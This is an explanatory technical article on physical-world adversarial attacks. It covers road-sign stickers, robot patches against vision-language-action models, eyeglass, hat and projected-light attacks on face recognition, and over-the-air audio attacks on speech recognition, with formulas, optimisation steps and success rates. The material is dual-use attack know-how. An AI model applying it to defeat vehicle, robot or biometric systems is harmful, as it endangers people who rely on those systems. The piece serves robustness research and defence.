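# Carrying adversarial-robustness methods from autonomous vehicles to robots, biometric identification and speech recognition

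## Four kinds of perception system and how they are attacked

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning system to work correctly when someone deliberately manipulates its input. The manipulated input, called an adversarial example, is a picture, object or sound altered to make a model give a wrong output. The alteration is called the perturbation, written δ, so the model receives x + δ instead of the clean input x. These attacks happen while the system is in use. Tampering with a model's training data is a separate problem called data poisoning.

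Much of the physical-world research concerns autonomous vehicles because an attacker can alter a road sign without access to a car's computer. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) chose road signs partly for this reason in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. Robots, face and voice identification, and speech recognition also use neural networks, and researchers have tried many of the same attacks and defences on them. Some work unchanged, some need a new component, and some fail. How well they carry over depends a good deal on what the model outputs and what the machine does with that output.

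### One input through each system

When a car approaches a junction, its camera sends each frame to an object detector, a network that finds and names things in a picture. The detector returns a list of boxes, each with coordinates, a score for how likely it is to contain an object, and a class such as "stop sign" or "pedestrian". Other software links the boxes from frame to frame, predicts where moving objects will go, and passes the result to a planner that brakes or steers. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) lists attacks at nearly every stage of this process: traffic sign recognition, vehicle detection, trajectory prediction, lane segmentation, the processing of LiDAR (laser range) data, and SLAM, the technique by which a vehicle maps its surroundings and finds its own position on the map. Some of these outputs are class labels,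 such as the name of a sign, but others are numbers, such as the corners of a box or the predicted path of a cyclist.

A vision-language-action (VLA) model controls a robot arm by turning a camera image and a written instruction directly into movements, without first producing a list of objects. *OpenVLA* (2024) describes an open-source example with 7 billion parameters. Two vision encoders turn an image of 224 × 224 pixels into feature vectors, and a small projector network maps these into the input space of a language model, which then writes an action the way it would write words. An action has seven numbers: three for the change of position, three for rotation and one for the gripper. The developers divided the range of each number into 256 bins and replaced the 256 least used tokens in the model's vocabulary with those bins, so the model chooses a movement by choosing seven tokens. It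 runs about six times a second on one consumer graphics card. The arm operates in a closed loop, meaning that each movement changes the next camera image.

OpenVLA's outputs are therefore class labels, though unusual ones. Some other robot models don't output class labels at all. *Embodied Operators and Benchmarking* (2026) contrasts OpenVLA with π0, which starts from random noise and refines it into a block of continuous commands.

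A biometric system that recognises faces first finds the face in the picture and aligns it to a standard pose. A network then turns it into an embedding, a vector that represents the face. The system compares this vector with one stored at enrolment and accepts the match if their similarity exceeds a threshold. Checking a claimed identity against one record is called verification, and searching many records for a match is called identification. The final decision looks like a label (yes or no, or a name), but the network outputs a vector, and the people it must tell apart may not have appeared in its training data. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) places the face-recognition door lock at the simplest end of its scale of machines that sense and act, because an attacker can only target what the lock's sensor takes in. The lock has no planner that could be attacked or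 that could compensate for a recognition error.

Voice biometrics belongs with biometric identification, even though it shares a microphone with speech recognition. A speaker recogniser should identify the same person whatever they say, while a speech recogniser should produce the same words whoever is speaking. Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2021) treat the two as separate tasks in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on voice systems. Both tasks share early processing steps, however, and some attacks work on both. In *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems*, for example, Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues (2019) set out to build hidden commands that don't require knowledge of a particular model or a particular set of microphones and loudspeakers.

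Automatic speech recognition (ASR) turns sound into text. *Hidden Voice Commands* (Carlini, Mishra et al., 2016) divides the process into four steps. First, the system filters out near-silence and frequencies beyond the range of the human voice. Second, it cuts the remaining signal into frames of about 20 milliseconds and computes features for each, almost always with the Mel-frequency cepstral transform, which, roughly speaking, extracts the dominant frequencies. Third, a model matches the features to candidate texts. Fourth, the system ranks the candidates using grammar rules and neighbouring words. The output is a sequence of variable length. Each word is chosen from a list, but there are far too many possible sentences to treat each one as a separate label.

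### The attacker's problem

Most attacks on these systems are versions of a single optimisation problem, which Yan and Yin give in its usual constrained form. In slightly different notation, the attacker looks for the δ that solves

maximise L(f(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here f is the model, y is the correct answer, and L is the loss, a number that grows as the output gets worse. The perturbation budget ε limits the size of δ, as measured by the norm ‖δ‖. Under the maximum norm, no single pixel may change by more than ε; under the Euclidean norm, the limit applies to the change as a whole. This formula describes an untargeted attack, in which the attacker accepts any wrong answer. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a particular wrong answer y* and minimises L(f(x + δ), y*) instead.

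Neural networks are differentiable, because training requires it, so an attacker with access to the model can compute how L responds to each pixel or sound sample. The fast gradient sign method takes one step in the direction that raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L)

Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and brings the result back within the perturbation budget after each one. These formulas are not specific to roads, faces or sound. Defenders use the same maximisation to make adversarial examples against a model and train the model on them, which is called adversarial training.

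The budget is less universal. It comes from digital images, where a small ε keeps the change invisible, but printing and photographing an image destroys changes that small. *Accessorize to a crime* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2016) measured this for faces. Digitally, altering each pixel of the face by 1.7 colour units on average was enough to fool the networks, but printing a perturbation and scanning it back in produced an average error of 22.9 units per pixel. Physical attackers therefore mostly limit the area of the change instead of its magnitude, using an adversarial patch, a visible, printable pattern confined to one part of the scene. Eykholt and colleagues represent this limit as a mask, a grid with ones where the stickers go and zeros elsewhere. Carlini and colleagues don't require the attack to be close to a clean input. They accept any sound that the recogniser transcribes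 as the desired command and that a person would not recognise as speech. The second condition depends on human listeners and can't be checked with a norm.

A threat model describes the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and opportunities to retry. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker lacks the parameters and usually works from the model's outputs, which vary in how much they reveal. Yan and Yin distinguish score-based attacks, where the model returns its confidence values, from decision-based attacks, where it returns only the final category. A robot's model can instead return actions. The black-box attacker in *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) submits images and instructions and receives a predicted sequence of actions. That attacker may place one patch in the robot's field of view but may not alter the instruction, the robot's state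 or the model.

Limits on what an attacker can alter matter as much as limits on what the attacker knows. *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (2018), a later paper by the eyeglass team, describes attackers who cannot edit the image and control only physical objects that appear in it. Attackers also differ in how many times they can try. The black-box attacker of Carlini and colleagues tests candidate sounds on a recogniser in advance, as often as needed, without the victim finding out. Someone standing at a border gate cannot do this unless they can get hold of the same system and practise on it beforehand.

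### How the loss changes from field to field

For a classifier, y is a label and L is usually the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. Raising L far enough makes the model choose another label. Difficulties arise when the output is not a label.

A detector scores many candidate boxes, so to hide a stop sign the attacker has to lower the score of every box that covers it. The loss therefore typically includes the object scores of all those boxes, or the highest of them. Eykholt and colleagues instead designed their stickers to fool two sign classifiers, LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN, and cropped each image by hand. In stationary tests the classifiers gave the attacker's chosen label for 100% and 80% of the images, respectively. With looser, partly random crops these rates dropped to 70% and 60%. According to *Adversarial camera stickers*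 (2019), Lu and colleagues then showed that the signs did not fool the best detectors of the day, and *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out that vehicles use detectors more commonly than classifiers. Lu and colleagues' finding was already out of date as a claim about detectors in general. Eykholt and colleagues report an improved version of their method that attacks detectors without cropping, and Li and colleagues list several physical attacks on detectors from 2018 onwards.

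With robots the classifier's loss still runs, but it rewards the wrong thing. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, attacked OpenVLA, whose neighbouring bins differ by only about 0.007 in the movement they stand for. An attack that shifts the output into the next bin has caused a misclassification and changed almost nothing about where the arm goes. So the researchers built losses out of movement. One of them computes a "soft" action for each of the seven numbers, the average of all bins weighted by their probabilities:

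soft action = Σ (probability of bin × value of bin)

It then minimises the squared distance between this soft action and whichever end of the range is furthest from the correct movement. Another loss turns the gripper's direction in three-dimensional space away from the correct one. The targeted attack keeps plain cross-entropy, which makes sense because the attacker names an exact bin, so it doesn't matter which bins are neighbours. Task failures, which are failures of the whole system and not just the model, rose by up to 100% in simulation and 43% with a physical robot.

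This repair relies on probabilities over bins, which a model with continuous outputs does not have. *One Patch, Many Policies* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) attacks such a model, FastWAM, which produces 32 successive commands of seven numbers each. The attack runs the model on the scene with and without the patch, takes the internal vectors just before the model converts them into actions, and maximises the distance between the two. The attacker need not specify a wrong movement. On the simulated tasks, the average success rate fell from 95.5% to 32.5% with the better of the two distance measures tested. A patch of random colours lowered it to 62.25%, so about half of the drop came from putting an unfamiliar square on the table and the rest from optimising the patch.

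For an embedding match, y is a stored vector e, and the natural loss is a distance such as

L = 1 − cos(f(x + δ), e)

An attacker maximises the distance to their own record to avoid recognition, or minimises the distance to another person's record to pass as that person. Sharif and colleagues call these goals dodging and impersonation, and they correspond to untargeted and targeted attacks. An attack succeeds only if the distance crosses the threshold, so coming out as the nearest match may not be enough.

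The eyeglass experiment by Sharif and colleagues, often taken as the founding result for face biometrics, attacked classifiers rather than an embedding match. The two networks in its physical tests classified a face as one of 10 or one of 143 known people, and the attack used the ordinary classifier's loss. The results do show that a threshold can reduce the attack's success. One wearer, a 41-year-old white man, was classified as the actress Milla Jovovich in 87.87% of his images. The rate fell to 48.48% when the researchers also required a minimum probability before counting a match. For another wearer, whose target was the actor Clive Owen, it fell from 16.13% to zero. These are model errors from three wearers, who also wrote the paper, at a fixed distance from the camera in a room without exterior windows.

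For speech, the target is a sentence, and the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that sentence. Many systems have to sum this probability over all the ways of aligning the letters with the sound frames, because the attacker isn't told which 20 milliseconds should carry which letter. Untargeted attacks are much less useful here, because a voice assistant that receives gibberish will normally do nothing, whereas any misreading of a stop sign is dangerous. Carlini and colleagues therefore aimed at specific commands. Their black-box attack uses no gradients. It computes the features of a spoken command and turns them back into sound with some noise added, which removes much of the information that people rely on but the recogniser does not. Two smartphones recognised the distorted "OK Google" in 95% of trials, while 22% of human transcribers understood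 it. For "Call 911", the figures were 40% for the phones and 94% for people. It would be misleading to count that 40% as success, since the command was no longer hidden from people.

### Two meanings of transfer

"Transfer" has two meanings in this literature. Model transfer occurs when an adversarial example built on one model also fools another. Attackers rely on it when they cannot inspect the target. They build the example on a surrogate model that they can inspect and hope it fools the target too. "Transfer" can also mean that a method devised for one kind of system, such as road sign recognition, works on another, such as face recognition, though "carry over" is the better term for this.

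Abdullah, Warren and colleagues found in their experiments that attacks on speech and speaker models "almost universally fail to transfer", meaning that audio built against one recogniser usually fails against another. Gradient search still carried over from images to speech as a method, and an attacker with white-box access can run it again on each new model.

To judge whether a method carries over, it helps to identify which parts can stay and which must be replaced. The replacement may also need new access, data or equipment, or make the method less effective. Wang and colleagues' attack on OpenVLA kept the patch and the gradient search but replaced the untargeted loss. The new loss needs little beyond the correct action and the range of each movement. Replacing a pixel budget with a limit on what people can understand takes more resources. Carlini and colleagues had to pay several hundred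 online workers to listen to the recordings.

### Faces and voices before road signs

Physical attacks on speech recognition came before those on cars, although the best-known picture in this field is a stop sign with stickers on it. *Cocaine Noodles*, by Vaidya, Zhang and colleagues, showed that phones accept mangled voice commands which people take for noise. Carlini and colleagues obtained the same audio-mangling program, extended the work, and presented it at a security conference in August 2016. They wrote that they knew of no comparable attack on image recognition, in which a harmless-looking object fools the system when someone photographs it. But in July 2016 Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio had posted a preprint in which printed adversarial images fooled a classifier through a smartphone camera. *Adversarial camera stickers* credits Kurakin's group with the first real-world attack,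 which may be right for images but leaves out the earlier work on speech.

The eyeglass-frame attack followed on 24 October 2016. Sharif and colleagues cite the voice commands as a recent physical attack on speech recognition and distinguish them from their own work, which attacks systems with cameras. They based their optimisation on the work of Szegedy and colleagues, who had found that slight digital changes to an image can mislead a neural network. The stop-sign attack appeared in July 2017, though later papers often give the year as 2018.

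At least one part of the stop-sign method came from face recognition, and Eykholt and colleagues say so. Printers cannot reproduce every colour, so Sharif and colleagues had defined a non-printability score. For a single colour c in the perturbation it is

NPS(c) = Π |c − p|, multiplied over all printable colours p

The product is close to zero if c is near any colour the printer can produce, and large if it is far from all of them. To find the printable colours, they printed a palette, photographed it, and reduced the result to 30 representative values. The attacker adds the score to the loss so that the search avoids colours that would not print accurately. Eykholt and colleagues state that their printability term is based on this score. The only visible change is that the eyeglass version sums the score over all pixels, while the road-sign version sums it over the distinct colours.

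The rest of the eyeglass method needed more work. Sharif and colleagues had optimised one pair of frames over a set of photographs of the same person, taken under steady conditions. A sign seen from a moving car changes in size, angle and light, so Eykholt and colleagues optimised over photographs of signs taken under varying conditions and added synthetic changes. This follows expectation over transformation (EOT), which optimises a perturbation for its average effect over many simulated views. They replaced the eyeglass-shaped area with a graffiti-shaped mask and dropped the term that kept the frames' colours smooth. Most of the extra work was fieldwork. They photographed signs from 5 to 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60 degrees, then filmed from a car that started about 250 feet away and drove at up to 20 miles an hour. When a real stop sign carried black and white stickers, LISA-CNN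 gave the attacker's chosen speed-limit label in 84.8% of the frames sampled from that drive.

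## Physical perturbations that survive changing conditions

The stop-sign stickers worked through most of an approach by car, which is unusual. A patch that fools a detector as an image file can lose most of its effect when printed. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (Biton, Shams and colleagues, 2025) measured this loss with two object detectors and five objects: a car, a stop sign, a bottle, a cup and a potted plant. The detectors' average confidence in the right object was 0.97 without a patch, 0.66 with digital patches and 0.90 with the same patches printed as stickers, so printing removed about three quarters of the effect.

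This happened even though the stickers came from an industrial printer costing about $35,000 and the camera was half a metre away. Printing shifted the colours, and the cameras added noise. In a laboratory under constant conditions, about 78% of pixels changed value between photographs taken 30 seconds apart.

### Averaging over conditions

The usual remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT), which Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced. An ordinary attack optimises δ for one fixed image. EOT optimises it for the whole range of images that a camera might record:

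maximise E over t ~ T of L(f(t(x + δ)), y)

Here t is a transformation, such as a rotation combined with a change of brightness. T is the distribution from which the attacker draws transformations, and E is the average over those draws. A targeted attack minimises the same average with y* in place of y. Each round of the search has five steps:

1. Draw a transformation t from T, say a rotation of 12 degrees and a slight darkening.
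2. Apply t to the perturbed input x + δ, which gives the image the model would receive under those conditions.
3. Run the model on that image and compute the loss.
4. Repeat this for several other draws and average the losses.
5. Work out how the average changes with each element of δ, adjust δ in the direction that improves it, and bring δ back within its limit.

The next round uses fresh draws, so δ cannot overfit to one small set of views. Suppose one perturbation gives a loss of 9 at one viewing angle and 0.1 at four others, while another gives a loss of 3 at all five. An attack optimised for the first angle alone would select the first perturbation. EOT selects the second because its average loss is 3, compared with about 1.9 for the first.

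To compute the gradient in the fifth step, the attacker has to trace it back through t as well as the model. This is easy for flat images, because rotating, shifting or brightening them is simple arithmetic on the pixels. Solid objects need a renderer, a program that draws the object from a given position with a given surface pattern. Athalye and colleagues noticed that once the pose is fixed, each pixel of the drawing is a weighted sum of pixels in the surface pattern, plus a constant. Rendering can therefore be written as Mx + b, where x is the surface pattern and the renderer computes M and b for each pose.

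They also changed how the attack limits δ. It now penalises the average difference between t(x + δ) and t(x), because the limit should reflect how different the object looks to an observer. This difference is measured in a colour space where distances roughly match human perception.

To test the method on flat images, Athalye and colleagues altered 1,000 photographs, each with a randomly chosen wrong label as its target, and tested each one on an image classifier under 1,000 new transformations. The classifier gave the target label 96.4% of the time on average, against 0.01% for the unaltered photographs. For 200 combinations of a simulated 3D object and a target label, the average was 83.4%, but some combinations did much worse. They then 3D-printed two objects, a turtle and a baseball, and took 100 photographs of each. The classifier labeled the turtle a rifle in 82 photographs and a turtle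 in 2, and it labeled the baseball an espresso in 59 and a baseball in 10. These are all model errors, since no machine acted on the labels.

Covering more conditions requires a larger perturbation. For example, robustness to rotations of up to 30 degrees takes a smaller perturbation than robustness to rotation, shifting and rescaling together. If T is too broad for the permitted size of δ, no solution exists, and success is not guaranteed under conditions outside T. A perturbation can also succeed on average while failing completely from some directions, which matters if the attacker can't choose where the camera stands.

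### Road signs

Eykholt and colleagues developed their road-sign method, Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), at about the same time. It averages too, but it gets its conditions differently. Their formula, in the notation used here, is

minimise λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + E over xᵢ of L(f(xᵢ + Aᵢ(M·δ)), y*)

Here M is the sticker mask, NPS is the non-printability score, and λ sets how strongly the search favours small changes. Each xᵢ is an image of the clean sign. Many are real photographs taken from various distances and angles and in different lighting, so the sign in them is already transformed. The function Aᵢ rotates and scales the stickers to fit the sign in each image. The researchers added random crops, brightness changes and geometric distortions by computer.

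Eykholt and colleagues justify using photographs by arguing that purely synthetic transformations can miss subtle physical effects. Athalye and colleagues object that taking and preparing many photographs for every adversarial example takes a lot of work and is sometimes infeasible. They also argue that the approach doesn't extend to solid objects, because a pattern on the surface has no simple mapping to the image.

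The position of the mask also mattered. To find good positions, Eykholt and colleagues first searched the entire sign with a penalty that favours changing few pixels. They then ran the search again with a mask over the areas where the changes had clustered.

The attack was more reliable when it altered more of the sign. LISA-CNN classified a full-size printed poster of a subtly altered stop sign as a speed limit sign in all 15 test photographs. Stickers shaped like graffiti lettering caused the same error in 10 of 15. Four of the five failures were at five feet and the fifth was at ten feet, 30 degrees to the side; the stickers worked in every photograph taken from farther away. Block-shaped stickers failed against GTSRB-CNN in 3 of 15 photographs, and all three were taken from an angle. These rates come from small samples, and the failures are not spread evenly over the conditions. In the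 drive-by test, GTSRB-CNN gave 87.5% of the sampled frames the attacker's intended label.

The same procedure worked indoors at shorter distances. A sticker on a microwave made a general-purpose image classifier classify the microwave as a phone in 9 of 10 photographs, and a sticker on a coffee mug made it classify the mug as a cash machine in 10 of 14.

Later work also varies the object. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) describes plain black or white stickers that go in the same place on every street sign, so the attacker doesn't need a separate design for each type. In the EOT formula, the sign x becomes another condition to cover.

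### Patches seen by a robot

The view from a camera on a robot's wrist changes as the arm moves, and the gripper or an object often blocks what is on the table. Liu and colleagues' Object-Associated Patch Attack, which disrupted FastWAM, models both effects. It optimises a single square patch, 25 centimetres wide, that lies under an object the robot has to handle. The wrist camera and a camera covering the whole scene both see the patch.

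For each draw, the method picks a rotation, a brightness and a contrast, and applies the same values in both views, since there is only one physical patch. It then calculates where the four corners of the patch fall in each camera's image and stretches the pattern to fit. A visibility mask V handles occlusion. For each pixel, V is 1 if the patch is at least as close to the camera as the rest of the scene, within a small tolerance, and 0 if something stands in front of it. The image that the robot's model receives is

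(1 − V) · scene + V · patch

so a gripper passing over the patch hides it in the simulation as it would in a real room. Each update draws one moment from each of ten different tasks and averages over them, and the search makes 8,000 updates. The loss is still the distance between internal vectors.

Liu and colleagues sample the patch's orientation and colours widely, but not its position relative to the object. When they moved one of the optimised patches to three other spots on the table, FastWAM completed between 76% and 85.25% of its tasks, compared with 35.25% when the patch lay under the object. They take this as evidence that the patch is effective because of its association with an object. But they optimised the patch only under an object, so it may be weaker elsewhere partly because they never sampled those positions. Testing a patch optimised for the other spots would help separate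 the two explanations.

A flat patch also looks thin from a low camera angle. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, used a ball with a radius of 3 centimetres instead. Their sampled conditions are any rotation of the pattern, a change of scale of up to 20% either way, a shift that mimics the ball turning, and moderate changes of contrast and brightness. They treat the robot's model as a black box, so they can't compute gradients. They add a random pattern Δ of plus and minus ones to the surface pattern P, subtract it again, and compare the results:

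estimated gradient = [L(P + cΔ) − L(P − cΔ)] / 2c · Δ⁻¹

Here c is a small step size and Δ⁻¹ divides by each element of Δ. If adding the pattern lowers the attacker's loss, the search moves in that direction. Each estimate needs only two evaluations, but each evaluation runs a whole simulated task. The optimisation took about a week on one data-centre graphics card. On a physical two-armed robot, the ball lowered average success over five tasks from 43.2% to 17.6% for one model, RDT, and from 60.2% to 28.4% for another, π0. The drops reflect failures of the whole system. In simulation, a ball with a 5-centimetre radius was less effective than the smaller one because it often moved partly out of view as the arm moved.

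An attacker may also have too few examples of the conditions a patch will face. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) optimised a patch using only the opening frames of a task and tested it on the rest. (They are a different group from the Wang and Han who attacked OpenVLA in 2024.) On tasks that involve spatial relations, a patch built from 10 frames caused 33.4% of attempts to fail. A patch built from 20 frames caused 70.4% to fail, and using 30 or 40 frames hardly changed the result. So the first 20 frames seem to represent most of what the robot sees later, at least in tasks that last a few hundred steps.

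### Glasses, hats and projected light

Faces are curved and they move, so glasses slide down the nose, the front of a hat bends around the forehead, and a projected pattern stretches across the cheek when the head turns. But a face-recognition system aligns each face to a standard pose before it computes the embedding, which removes much of the variation in size and tilt that a road-sign attacker has to account for.

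For impersonation, with e as the target's stored vector, the EOT formula becomes

minimise E over t ~ T of 1 − cos(f(t(x + δ)), e)

For dodging, the attacker maximises the same average with their own stored vector.

The eyeglass attack of Sharif and colleagues already averaged over photographs of the wearer. Athalye and colleagues say that it solves a different problem, because the photographs were all taken head-on. The two methods seem to differ mainly in the range of conditions they cover. Replacing the transformations sampled by Athalye and colleagues with these photographs gives the same formula, although there is then no reason to expect the frames to work from the side.

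*AdvHat* (2019), by Komkov and Petiushko, puts an adversarial pattern on a printed sticker on the front of a hat to attack ArcFace, a face-recognition network that outputs embeddings. The method curves and tilts an image of the sticker to match how it would sit on the hat, then pastes it into a photograph of the wearer. The attack tries to minimize a loss based on the cosine similarity between the embedding of the altered photograph and the wearer's stored embedding.

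*ProjAttacker* (2025), by Yuanwei Liu and colleagues, needs nothing on the face, because a projector supplies the pattern as light. This changes what the attacker can do to each pixel. To a first approximation,

recorded colour = reflectance of the skin × (room light + projected light)

and projected light can't be negative. A printed sticker can make a bright area dark, but a projector can only make it brighter, and by an amount that depends on the surface and on the other light in the room. Biton and colleagues found the same dependence with ordinary objects: projected patches worked better on lighter surfaces and with stronger projectors. For a face, the wearer's skin therefore becomes part of the transformation t.

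Instead of simulating physical conditions, Biton and colleagues project a pattern onto the real object, photograph it, update the pattern from the photograph, and repeat. This method needs no printer, and its search includes the camera's actual noise. However, their threat model assumes a static object. Their outdoor targets were a parked car and a stop sign, whereas a person's head would move during the many rounds of projection.

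The threshold causes a difficulty that doesn't arise with sign classifiers. Suppose a system accepts a match when the similarity exceeds 0.5. One pair of glasses gives a similarity of 0.45 in every photograph, and another gives 0.6 in half of them and 0.2 in the rest. EOT selects the first pair because its average is higher, 0.45 against 0.40, but that pair is never accepted, while the second is accepted half the time. An attacker can correct for this by optimising the share of photographs in which the similarity exceeds the threshold. That share changes in jumps, so a gradient search needs a smooth approximation of it.

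### Sound played in a room

When a loudspeaker plays a recording, the microphone picks up the direct sound followed by echoes from the walls, floor and furniture. *Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018), by Carlini and Wagner, showed that small changes to a sound file can make a recogniser output a sentence the attacker chooses. But the altered files went directly into the recogniser, and they stopped working when played over the air.

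In *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (2018), Yakura and Sakuma carried EOT over to sound. Their transformation is an impulse response, written h, which is what a microphone records when someone makes a very short click in a room. It contains every echo with its delay and loudness, so it allows a computer to predict what any other sound would be like in the same room. The calculation, called convolution, adds up delayed and weakened copies:

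recorded sound at time n = Σ over k of h(k) · s(n − k)

where s is the sound that the loudspeaker plays. Yakura and Sakuma collected impulse responses from many environments and optimised the perturbation for its average effect over all of them:

minimise E over h of L(f(Conv_h(x + BPF(δ))), y*)

Conv_h is the convolution with h, and y* is the sentence the attacker wants. Each recorded sample is a weighted sum of played samples, just as each pixel in Athalye and colleagues' renderings is a weighted sum of pixels on the object's surface. The attacker can therefore compute gradients through a room's acoustics as easily as through a change of viewpoint.

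BPF is a band-pass filter that confines the perturbation to frequencies between 1,000 and 4,000 hertz. It is meant to keep the search from relying on sounds that the equipment may not reproduce or pick up, a purpose similar to that of the printability score for stickers.

Whether people notice the perturbation is a separate matter. In images, attackers limit the change of colour or disguise a visible patch as graffiti. For sound they can use masking, the effect by which a loud sound makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible. From the original recording, a model of human hearing calculates a threshold θ for each moment and frequency, below which a listener should hear nothing extra. A typical penalty adds up only the part of the perturbation that rises above it:

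Σ over times and frequencies of max(0, power of δ − θ)

The limit on the perturbation now varies with the recording, because a loud chord can hide much more added sound than a pause between words, which hides almost none. A uniform ε would allow too little perturbation during the chord and an audible amount during the pause. The calculation also replaces some of the listening tests that Carlini and colleagues needed for their hidden voice commands, although it only predicts what an average listener would hear.

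*Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019), by Qin and colleagues, used both masking and simulated rooms, but tested robustness to echoes only in simulation. *Imperio* (2019) tested the combination in real rooms. It attacked Kaldi, a hybrid recogniser in which a neural network scores short stretches of sound and a separate statistical model joins them into words. The attack draws simulated rooms at random, so the attacker doesn't need to measure the room where the sound will play. It produced working over-the-air examples both with and without the hearing thresholds.

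Making a perturbation robust tends to make it easier to hear. A perturbation that works in many rooms generally needs to be stronger, just as Athalye and colleagues found for perturbations that work from many viewpoints, and a stronger one is harder to keep below the threshold of hearing. Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi (2023) write in *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* that most methods first find a perturbation that works and then adjust it for echoes and audibility. Their method accounts for both from the start, using a neural network to generate new impulse responses during the search. They tested the results in simulation, over the air, and with human listeners, as is necessary to show that a perturbation is both robust and hard to hear.

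### How much of the effect comes from the optimisation

A robot may fail because of a patch's optimised pattern, or because an unfamiliar coloured square is under the object it is supposed to pick up. Distinguishing these explanations requires comparing the patch with an unoptimised one of the same size in the same place, rather than with an empty table.

Liu and colleagues ran this control on five robot models. The table gives the percentage of simulated tasks that each model completed, with each figure based on 400 attempts. They optimised the patches on FastWAM only, so the results for the other models also depend on how well the patches transfer between models.

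| Robot model | No patch | Random patch | Better optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM | 95.50 | 62.25 | 32.50 |
| LaWAM | 99.00 | 92.25 | 36.75 |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.50 | 86.00 | 38.75 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.25 | 87.50 | 49.25 |
| π0 | 93.00 | 76.25 | 24.25 |

The random patch accounts for about half of the total drop in success rate on FastWAM but only about a ninth on LaWAM. The two models perform almost equally well on a clear table, so their normal success rates could not have shown how much to correct for the random patch, and each new model needs its own random-patch control.

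The effect of optimising the patch varied between groups of tasks, which the averages don't show. On tasks that test spatial relations, FastWAM completed 55% with the random patch and 58% and 49% with the two optimised ones. Each figure comes from 100 attempts, which gives a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so optimisation may have added nothing there. On tasks that test recognition of different objects, FastWAM completed 69% with the random patch but only 10% and 8% with the optimised ones.

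The control also makes a rival attack look less effective. TAPDreamer, another optimised patch that Liu and colleagues adapted to their set-up, lowered π0's success from 93% to 74.5%, but the random patch lowered it almost as far, to 76.25%. This may underrate TAPDreamer, because a method can perform worse when competitors implement it than when its developers do. Liu and colleagues did not use the control in their most striking test, in which they moved each patch under a second object. The five models completed only 7 of 300 attempts with the most damaging patch, but without a random patch for comparison, it is unclear how much the square itself contributed.

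*Hidden in Plain Sight* has a similar control, the natural-looking patch from which its optimisation starts. Against OpenVLA in simulation, the reported attack success rate was 23.5% with no patch, so the measure evidently includes failures that occur without an attacker. The rate rose to 39.5% with the unoptimised patch and 86% with the black-box attack. The optimisation therefore added 46.5 percentage points. Subtracting the no-patch rate instead would give 62.5, which includes the effect of the unoptimised patch.

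Yang and colleagues compare their patterned ball with no ball, but not with a plain or randomly coloured one. When they added random lighting, different materials and irrelevant objects to the simulated scenes, without the adversarial ball, π0's success fell from roughly three quarters of tasks to roughly one third. An ordinary ball might well affect its performance too.

In their road-sign tests, Eykholt and colleagues count a photograph as a success only if the classifier reads the clean sign correctly from the same distance and angle. They write that this ensures the perturbation caused the error. The check rules out bad light and awkward angles as the cause, but it doesn't show whether any stickers of that size and position would confuse the classifier. Athalye and colleagues likewise photographed unpatterned versions of their turtle and baseball, which the classifier always recognised,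 but they did not photograph versions with a random pattern.

This is less serious than it sounds, because both groups ran targeted attacks. Random stickers may well stop a classifier from reading a stop sign, but they are unlikely to make it report the same chosen speed limit from both 5 and 40 feet. A random-sticker control would have been more useful for the untargeted results. With looser crops, Eykholt and colleagues' stickers produced some wrong label in 90% of images for LISA-CNN and 100% for GTSRB-CNN. Plain stickers like those in *Adversarial Universal Stickers* have no pattern to randomise, so the natural control is the same sticker elsewhere on the sign.

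Similar reasoning applies to faces and speech. Any large pair of glasses frames hides part of the face and can make recognition harder, so an attack that aims to avoid recognition should be compared with ordinary frames of the same shape. Ordinary frames are much less likely to make the wearer pass as one particular person, though the chance is not negligible when the system knows only ten people. Noise of any kind makes a speech recogniser make more errors, so an attack measured by the number of wrong words should be compared with equally loud noise. This comparison is hardly needed if the attack counts as successful only when the recogniser outputs a complete sentence chosen by the attacker.

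### What each field has to replace

The averaging step is the same in all four fields. It doesn't even depend on gradients, as the patterned ball shows. What the attacker puts into the average differs:

| Field | Conditions the attacker samples | Limits on the perturbation | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road signs | distance, angle, light, crop | sticker-shaped mask, printable colours | wrong label |
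| Robots | rotation, brightness, contrast, stage of the task, view of each camera | size of the patch or ball, place in the scene | changed internal vectors or movements |
| Faces | pose, curvature, light on skin | area of the glasses or hat, or light that can only brighten | similarity of embeddings |
| Speech | room echoes | frequency band, hearing threshold | chosen sentence |

The loss is usually the easiest of these to replace, because it follows from the model's output. The conditions take more work, and researchers disagree about whether to record or simulate them. Eykholt and colleagues rely on photographs because simulations omit some real conditions. However, *Imperio* reports that audio examples optimised over simulated rooms were more robust than those optimised with measured impulse responses.

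Simulation suits echoes better than printed colour or light on skin. Echoes follow fairly simple physics, and a program can generate thousands of plausible rooms in the time it takes to measure one, so the variety makes up for small inaccuracies. Printed colour and light on skin are harder to predict, and an error in simulating them affects every simulated view in the same way, so adding more views does not correct it. Athalye and colleagues dealt with inaccurate colour printing by treating the error as random, letting each colour channel vary by up to about 30% in their simulation. That made their objects robust to a printer they could not model exactly, but they expected that a more accurate printer or a finer model of its colours would have allowed a smaller perturbation.

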